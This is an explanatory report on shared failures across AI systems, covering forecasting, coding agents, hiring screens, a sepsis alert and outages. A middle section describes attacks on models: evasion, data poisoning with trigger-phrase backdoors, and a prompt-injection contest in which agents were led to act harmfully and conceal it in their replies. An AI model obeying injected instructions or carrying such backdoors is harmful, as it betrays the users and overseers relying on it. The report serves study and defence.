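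### Forecasts, and whether people pick up the bias

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The events had all been decided between 2019 and 2025, so some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. Spiro therefore removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with great confidence, and the average correlation went from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter can't catch questions whose outcomes were in only one model's training data.

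A bigger problem is that these correlations can be high even when the forecasts are unrelated. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors contain the same outcome, which pushes the correlation up. If two people independently answered every question with a random number between 40 and 60 per cent, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99. Spiro compares the models with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research rather than measuring it on these questions. The three models may well share biases, but the correlation of 0.77 overstates how much.

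Other forecasting tests support the same conclusion without relying on that calculation. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94. Averaging the seven forecasts improved on a typical single model by only 0.005 on an error score where the models ranged from 0.506 to 0.546. This suggests that the models shared errors as well as recognising the same stronger teams. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) also found that the strongest standard models were very similar, although xAI's Grok 4 and a specially trained version of an OpenAI model differed more. Buyers can therefore find some variety, but they have to measure it.

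Spiro also tested whether people had absorbed the models' biases. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers. They also moved towards the truth, as forecasts normally do when news comes in, and once Spiro allowed for this, the remaining shift towards the models was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also much more accurate than these models and had little reason to copy them, whereas an officer with many claims to process and a ready-made draft has more reason to do so.

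### Programs written separately from one specification

Long before language models existed, some engineers proposed having several teams write the same program and using the majority answer, on the assumption that the teams' mistakes would be unrelated. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In a million random tests, the programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

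*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages gave 69 attempts, 48 of which produced a program that passed the entry tests. Out of a million random inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

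Most of the shared failures came from the same geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than the smallest circle that covers them when the points form a long, flat triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

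When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and had each group vote, the average number of failures still fell, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. Voting couldn't remove the shared mistake. About two thirds of the groups never failed, but the rest failed 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so anyone who had known to choose that agent would not have needed a vote.

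Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models, which suggests that the result is not peculiar to one missile specification. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the improvement possible if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible improvement.

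### How much a second supplier adds

Nogueira and colleagues compared different models with repeated attempts by one model. An office choosing a checker could also buy a different model from its present supplier, so it needs to know whether switching suppliers would reduce shared errors further. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families, using 15 models with public weights. It used simple classifiers to judge from each model's internal activity whether claims were true or false. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims classified as true for both models fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

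A correlation can fall this much with so little effect because joint errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose each model accepts 10 per cent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 4.2 per cent of them, and with 0.26, both accept 3.3 per cent. If the office kept the more correlated pair but found versions that each accept only 5 per cent, both would accept 2.0 per cent. In this example, halving each model's error rate reduces shared errors more than switching to a different family does. The formula does not account for the harm from each error, which is far greater when an office wrongly refuses a disability claim than when it sends a letter to the wrong desk.

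Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 suppliers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, about twice the 2.3 per cent predicted from the correlations between pairs. That is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model. The models were recent in June 2026, but suppliers replace models within months, and a customer would have to repeat the measurement after each change.

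Choosing among the 67 models' answers could not have solved those 17 problems. Ghanem suggests adding checks that don't depend on a trained model, such as fixed rules and formal proofs, for the kinds of error they can cover. For the benefit office, a few lines of code could compare the monthly pay on a claimant's payslip with the yearly total in the employer's wage record. That check would catch the error if a model read monthly pay as weekly pay, whichever company sold the model, but it couldn't be used to assess a doctor's letter.

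## Experiments on attacks that work against many models

A mistake that several models share does limited damage if people trigger it only by accident. If two models both misread one in a thousand doctors' letters, few claimants will happen to send such a letter. But an attacker who finds such a letter can send it every day, and can try it on every other office whose model might have the same weakness. Accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform under attack, so researchers attack models and count how many attacks succeed.

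*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's classification of such attacks. It covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, not conventional hacking such as stealing a supplier's passwords. It separates attacks on training from attacks on a finished model, then sorts them by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong results, extract private information or get it to do something its owner has forbidden. The attacker may have a complete copy of the model (a white-box attack), see only the answers it gives (a black-box attack) or know something in between. An outsider would normally know little about the county benefit office's model, but if the supplier built it on a model that anyone can download, the attacker can study a copy of that underlying model.

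### Altered inputs

Suppose the office uses a model to spot forged documents. The model gives each scan a score, and the office rejects any scan that scores above 0.5. The score depends on hundreds of thousands of pixels, and tiny changes to many of them can add up to a large change in the score, even though a person would see the same document. NIST calls altering an input to fool a model this way an evasion attack. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which changes lower the score fastest. Without a copy, they can submit altered scans and watch how the results change, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 attempts with recent methods. They can also train a substitute model, find an alteration that fools it, and try that alteration on the real one.

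The attacker needs to control only the input. The shared layer is the model itself, or training data that different suppliers have in common. According to Vassilev and colleagues, alterations that fool one model often fool others because separately trained models divide inputs into classes in similar ways. In one experiment they describe, adding a single faint pattern to images caused errors on most of them, and the same pattern worked on models of different designs.

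Researchers have proposed many defences, and three have held up reasonably well. Developers can add altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. They can run the model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and take the most common answer. For small networks, they can also prove mathematically that no change below a certain size will alter the result. The first two methods usually make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the proofs take too much computing for large models. Many other defences failed against attacks designed specifically for them, and one team broke 13 defences this way.

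### Data poisoning

Data poisoning changes the model rather than the input, so the attacker has to get material into the model's training data. For a foundation model, much of that data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of those addresses and replace the content there. Every product built on a poisoned model may inherit the fault.

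A poisoner can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An office that tested its new model on a thousand old claims would not find the backdoor, because none of the claims would contain the phrase.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. In this project by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more ordinary text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents,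 each made of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They also varied the amount of ordinary text for the two smaller sizes and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

They then gave the models 300 passages with and without the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's, a share about 22 times as large. If success had depended on the share, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

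Writing gibberish is a narrow behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. An attacker could still use it to stop a service by putting the trigger into documents that the model has to read. But the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to approve false claims, which is a subtler behaviour.

Souly and colleagues produced a more dangerous behaviour by poisoning fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model. A Llama model with 8 billion weights learned to answer harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the researchers raised the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000. However, developers choose the fine-tuning data, so an attacker might have to infiltrate the contractors who write it.

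The researchers didn't test whether backdoors planted early survive the safety training that comes before release, which is the biggest gap for organisations that buy finished products. In a further experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for models much larger than 13 billion weights. In its own account of the study, Anthropic argues that attackers' main obstacle is getting material they control into the training data, rather than producing enough documents, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

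Developers can check that downloaded files match the publisher's digital fingerprints, filter out suspicious documents and scan the finished model for backdoors. Filtering works best when the poison makes up a large part of the data, so a few hundred poisoned documents among many millions are hard to filter out. Researchers designed most scanning methods for image models and for triggers that always look the same.

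### Prompt injection

The hidden line in the doctor's letter can work because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as a single stream of text. The supplier may tell the model that everything after a certain point is a claimant's letter, but nothing in the design forces the model to treat that part only as information. The attacker only needs to control something the model will read, such as a letter, an email or a web page. The attack exploits the model and the supplier's standing instructions, and many customers may share both.

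*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models from nine suppliers. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the contest with government institutes and several of those suppliers, and hid the models' names from the contestants. In each of 41 scenarios, an AI agent carried out an ordinary task and came across text that the contestant had written. To win, the contestant usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing this in its final reply. In one scenario, the contestant had to use a marketing email to get an assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

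Contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648, or 3.2 per cent, succeeded. No model resisted every attack, and success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of supplier therefore makes a large difference, though more capable models weren't reliably safer. Even a model with a 0.5 per cent rate gives weak protection against someone who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

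Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. Contestants could adapt an attack that had beaten one model for use on another, so the results may exaggerate how readily attacks carry over, though real attackers can do the same. Many attacks didn't carry over. The researchers published 95 that had beaten a model from Alibaba's Qwen series but worked on none of the closed models.

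These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Contestants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas someone writing to a benefit office would have to guess both. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound, and only for single-turn attacks. The bound also holds only if real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than people competing for $40,000 in prizes.

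To defend against injected instructions, suppliers have trained models to rank the developer's instructions above anything in a document. Contestants nevertheless beat Meta's SecAlign, which had special training to resist injected instructions. Suppliers also use a second model to look for such instructions, or mark outside text so that the main model can recognise it. Vassilev and colleagues report that current defences don't stop every technique, and that a model used as a filter may fail in the same cases as the model it guards. They suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed. The county office, for example, could prevent the model that reads letters from changing claims.

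### Counting the attacks needed to defeat a group

Most tests measure how often attacks succeed against one model, or how many models fall to one attack. They don't measure how many separate attacks a criminal would need to defraud a whole sector. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a measure of this, called systemic adversarial robustness. It is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together defeat a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models in the group. A low value means that a few attacks are enough.

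Suppose five offices use five different models, A to E, and only three attacks exist:

| Attack | Models it defeats |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B |
| 2 | C, D, E |
| 3 | B, C, D |

The attacker can defeat 60 per cent of the models with either attack 2 or attack 3 alone, so the measure is 1/5, or 0.2. No single attack defeats all five models, but attacks 1 and 2 together do, so the measure for the whole group is 2/5, or 0.4. If each model could be defeated only by a different attack, the attacker would need five attacks, and the measure would be 1. Testing the models one at a time could not distinguish these two groups, because every model in both can be defeated by at least one attack.

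Researchers can't list every possible attack on a real model, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search step by step. They look for an attack that defeats as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. This method can find more attacks than necessary. In the example, a search that happened to start with attack 3 would still need attack 1 for model A and attack 2 for model E, using three attacks when two would be enough. The estimate is therefore an upper bound on the minimum number of attacks needed.

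They used the measure to study distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers use it to pass on a leading model's skills, and a buyer comparing two products may have no idea that both models had the same teacher. One group in the study had eight models from five developers, and another had five Qwen models and one Llama. The researchers compared each group in its original state, after training on outputs from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and after further training on outputs from Claude Opus. At each stage they took 100 harmful requests and searched for short strings of text that would make the models comply. The mean number of strings needed to defeat every model in the group was:

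| | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of eight | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Group of six | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |

The total fall was 29 per cent in the group of eight, mostly after the first teacher, and 47 per cent in the group of six, mostly after the second. Defeating half of a group was even easier, taking an average of 1.4 attacks in the group of eight and about one in the group of six after both rounds of training.

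The models may have picked up the same weak spots from their teachers, and each may also have become easier to defeat in general. Either change would let an attacker succeed with fewer attacks. Results from ten small language models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs help to separate the two explanations. The number of attacks needed to defeat 85 per cent of them fell by 15.0 per cent, while the models' individual resistance fell by only 5.3 per cent. In a simpler experiment with 20 models that read handwritten digits, all trained on one teacher's answers, the number of attacks needed fell substantially, with no noticeable loss of individual resistance.

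Shared weak spots therefore probably explain part of the decline. It is hard to say how much, because the experiment had no comparison group in which every model had a different teacher. Some of the decline could come from the extra training itself.

The experiments used only open models, and the main search method relied on the models' internal probabilities, which outsiders generally can't see in a closed commercial product. The attacks made models comply with harmful requests, and models that share this weakness won't necessarily misread the same pay slips or obey the same hidden instructions.

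The figures also depend on the search method. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same trend with other methods, including one that uses only the models' written answers. For that method, they selected the requests separately for the models before and after training, which makes the comparison less reliable. A low count is informative whatever the method, because the researchers have found a few attacks that work, but a high count may only mean that the search missed better ones.

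### From the laboratory to working systems

Researchers usually attack a model by itself, but customers use it as part of a larger product, where the same attack may fail. In tests on traffic-sign recognition, stickers that hide a stop sign worked well against academic models, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four car models from popular brands. They designed the stickers using publicly available recognition models, as an outsider would have to. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

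A likely reason is that once these cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they have driven past. An attacker hiding a stop sign must therefore prevent detection at every check, while one creating a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose a car checks for signs 20 times as it approaches, and an attack's success at each check is independent of the others. If a hiding attack has a 90 per cent chance of working at each check, the sign stays hidden throughout on only 12 per cent of approaches. An attack that creates a false sign, with just a 10 per cent chance of working at each check, succeeds at least once on 88 per cent of approaches.

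The average is low, but Wang and colleagues found that an existing attack could work every time against one function of a commercial system. An attack that rarely works across the market can therefore still work every time against everyone who bought a particular product.

Criminals can also use simpler methods than the ones researchers study. Vassilev and colleagues describe an investigation of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the investigators found 100 that someone had altered to get past it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating the best change. People also used simple methods to try to cheat a face-recognition service used by several American states' benefit systems. Many wore masks or showed the camera pictures of someone else.

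This supports the argument that real attackers seldom use laboratory methods, but the phishing sample contains only cases about which the detector was unsure. The investigators would never have seen a page altered so well that the detector confidently passed it.

The gap between experiments and real attacks is probably narrower for prompt injection. Contestants could attack through an ordinary web page, without access to the model's internals. A real attacker would know less about the agent's task but could learn a good deal by opening an account with the same product.

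Poisoning is harder to judge. The documented cases that Vassilev and colleagues list involve systems that kept learning from users after release, such as a Microsoft chatbot and Gmail's spam filter. A foundation model trained on web data before release could carry a backdoor for years without any sign of it in ordinary use, so the lack of known cases in such models is only weak evidence that none have been poisoned.

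## Records of automated decisions in hiring and health care

Experiments can show which mistakes AI models share, but not how many people have lost out because of them. Records of real decisions can help researchers estimate that number. Such records exist for a system that screened job applicants for 156 employers, and for one that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection.

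### How one vendor screened four million applications

Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions. Every application went through a model from Pymetrics, a vendor of hiring algorithms, between December 2018 and December 2022. More than half of the employers had yearly revenue above $5 billion.

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games. One, which involved popping balloons, measured appetite for risk, and others measured traits such as processing speed, trust and planning. For each client, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the job from random profiles in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5.

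On average, a position attracted 2,404 applications and the model recommended 58.2 per cent of them. Bommasani and colleagues count the rest as rejections, since a hiring manager with thousands of applications is unlikely to look at people the model didn't recommend. Pymetrics stored the game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days, so someone who applied to a second employer in that time was assessed on the same results, though usually by a different model.

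Researchers rarely see data like these. An employer knows whom it rejected, but not what happened when those people applied elsewhere. The vendor does know, but the study's researchers told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that most vendors keep their data private and that outsiders usually can't test the software without buying it. Pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not veto the findings. The researchers worry that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

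### Measuring rejection everywhere

Systemic rejection means that every organisation a person applies to rejects them. Researchers measure it much as they measure shared mistakes, by comparing the observed rate with the rate that independent decisions would produce. For example, if three employers each independently reject half their applicants, one in eight people who apply to all three will be rejected by all three.

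*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) had already applied this comparison to commercial AI services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. On one set of 2,000 spoken commands, three services had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 per cent. All three failed on 12.9 per cent of the commands, compared with the 2.7 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. The same pattern appeared in all eleven datasets, which also covered written opinions and facial expressions.

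Differences in difficulty alone could explain the pattern only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. Progress by one supplier did little to fix the cases that all three services got wrong. When a service improved, only 10 per cent of its newly correct answers, on average, were on cases that both its rivals got wrong, though these made up 27 per cent of the cases it could have fixed.

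Human experts' judgments can be just as uniform. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 photographs of skin lesions, and the dermatologists were more likely than the models to be right or wrong together. The models' results, unlike the dermatologists', were most alike on the darkest skin. All of these results come from test sets, so the errors did not affect anyone's job or diagnosis.

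The Pymetrics records made it possible to apply the method to real applicants. Of the people who made four applications, 10 per cent got no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who made ten. As a rough guide, if every position independently rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, these figures would be about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. The study's own baseline is more exact because it uses the rejection rate of each position a person applied to. For every number of applications, the share of people who got no recommendation was above that baseline.

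The two results are based on about 35,700 people who made four applications and only 522 who made ten, so the 4 per cent in the second group amounts to about 21 people. The study counts positions rather than employers, and some people may have applied several times to the same company. 84 per cent of applicants applied only once, so their records can't show whether rejections repeat.

Forty-two of the models served more than one company, so 142 pairs of employers shared a model. Few people applied to both employers in a pair, though, so most of the repeated rejections probably came from different models that weighed the same stored game results in similar ways.

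### Did the shared vendor cause the repeated rejections?

Applicants can also be rejected repeatedly because they are weaker than others. Suppose half of all applicants are well suited to the work and half are poorly suited, and each employer rejects 20 per cent of the first group and 64 per cent of the second. The overall rejection rate is 42 per cent, close to the real one. Even if the employers use separate systems, 8.5 per cent of people who apply four times will be rejected every time, not far below the observed 10 per cent. Among people who apply ten times, however, only 0.6 per cent will be, far below the observed 4 per cent. The study has no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so it can't separate the vendor's effect from that of real differences between applicants.

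For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues use data on employers that didn't all share a vendor. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection was about as common as it would have been if each company had decided independently. Among invented applicants with four applications, for example, 28.9 per cent heard back from nobody, compared with a predicted 33.3 per cent.

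This supports the baseline as a method but is weak evidence about the vendor's effect. The economists designed the CVs to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences that would lead separate employers to reject the same real person. Bommasani and colleagues also had to decide which CVs counted as the same applicant, since the details varied between applications.

A simulation gives better evidence on whether people rejected everywhere had applied only to jobs that didn't suit them. Since a model always gives the same score to the same game results, the researchers could find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. At their request, Pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through its other models, producing results for 939 people and 495 models. No one failed every model, and the least successful person got a recommendation from 52 of them, or about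 11 per cent.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to a more realistic set. If someone applied for job A, and another applicant for job A also applied for job B, job B went into the first person's set. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. The researchers drew random selections from each set and recorded how often a person failed every model drawn. That rate fell below 0.1 per cent after 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

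The simulation is therefore evidence that these applicants were suitable for some other jobs, at least as Pymetrics measured suitability. It doesn't show that they could have got those jobs, which might have been in another country or required a qualification that the games didn't test.

### Racial disparities that pooled figures hide

American regulators' rule of thumb is that a selection method deserves scrutiny if, for any job, one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Researchers at Pymetrics had applied this test to all positions combined and found no group below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

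But pooling can hide large differences between jobs, as in this invented example:

| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.57 |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths test, even though the two groups' selection rates are identical when the jobs are pooled. The other group's lower selection rate at the warehouse does not help an applicant for the finance job.

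When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.62 per cent of positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants and 5.32 per cent did for Asian applicants. These positions received 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black people and 14.74 per cent of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people. Only four positions fell below the threshold for White applicants, so pooling the positions seems to have diluted the disparities in the real data more than it cancelled them out.

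The cause is uncertain. Pymetrics never gave its models an applicant's name or race, and it tried to remove bias from each model. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, told Smith that she guesses behaviour in the games is a stand-in for race. Someone close to poverty, for example, may have good reason to avoid risk. She added that the models learned from each firm's current employees, who may not have been very diverse. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns Pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

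Only about 40 per cent of applicants stated their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 did, so they may have missed some disparities. A ratio below four fifths can lead to an investigation but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

All of these results come from one vendor. Its games differ from software that reads CVs, and its records end a month after ChatGPT's launch, so they can't show how language models treat applicants. The records also contain recommendations, not hires. Some clients divided applicants into three or five bands instead of two, and earlier research on smaller applicant pools found that employers shortlisted 18 to 31 per cent of people ranked in the bottom half. The records also can't show how many people stayed unemployed. If the number of jobs was fixed, other people presumably got the jobs that these applicants lost out on.

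### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise. By 2021, more than half of American hospitals used record software from Epic Systems. The company also sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the first version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

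In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospitals published an outside test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covering 38,455 hospital stays. The main measure was the AUC, the chance that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays.

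Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when doctors intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after doctors had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

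A later Michigan study found that the model's accuracy was 62 per cent before patients met the criteria for sepsis and only 53 per cent before anyone had ordered a blood culture, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that the model was relying partly on signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis. If so, it would tend to miss the same patients as the doctors, which would make it a poor second opinion. Epic replied that other organisations had studied the model in different clinical settings and published evidence that it helped patients.

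Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would work well at another.

The first wave of COVID-19 showed how one event can disrupt a shared product in many places at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, but daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363. The extra alerts added to the work of nurses who were already under strain, and Michigan switched the alerts off after its nurses complained. The researchers didn't check how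 many of the extra alerts were right, and some increase was reasonable, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

Those findings concern the first version. The second, released in 2022, is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients at four health systems, covering 227,091 hospital visits. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old.

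Each health system had first trained the new version on its own patients, so the study can't show how well it works without local training. The score threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The study also didn't measure whether the new version saved lives.

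*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits in another health system without showing staff the scores. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. Under the definition used to train the model, it was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common check for sepsis. The new version may therefore still depend partly on doctors' suspicions, though the four-system study found only a small drop in a similar test.

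A better version helps only the hospitals that install it. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, nearly three years after its release, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### What a single employer or hospital can see

In both cases, many organisations relied on one vendor's product and were unlikely to spot its flaws from their own records. A hospital at least learns which of its patients had sepsis, but to test the alert it needs records of thousands of stays, a sound definition of sepsis and a way to exclude predictions that came too late. If the results are poor, it can't tell whether the product or its own data is at fault until other hospitals run the same test.

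An employer that collects the data can compare recommendation rates by race for its own jobs, but it can't see whether the applicants it rejects are also rejected everywhere else. Toups and colleagues point out that no single decision-maker is responsible for such a pattern, so none has much reason to look for it. Pymetrics had the records from all its clients, but its published analysis pooled them. This is one reason Bommasani and colleagues want government agencies to monitor algorithmic monoculture.

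A hiring vendor that many employers use can reject the same person repeatedly. A patient is usually in only one hospital, so the harm from an alert that hospitals share falls on many different people, once each.

Local testing of predictive AI is now common in American hospitals but incomplete. A federal health agency, ASTP (2025), found that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes* reports that 82 per cent, presumably of those hospitals, had evaluated it for accuracy, but fewer had done so for all or most of their models. For untested models, a hospital may have only the vendor's claims about accuracy. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally performed worse in outside tests than in the company's own figures.

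## Records of outages at AI and cloud providers

The hiring models and sepsis alerts did harm while running normally. AI services also have outages, which are easier to study than wrong decisions because most large suppliers log them on public status pages.

### Three AI services fail on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok all failed within an hour and a half. Grok belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California:

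| Service | Began | Ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | 15:17 (first fix), 16:55 (incident closed) | A routing error |

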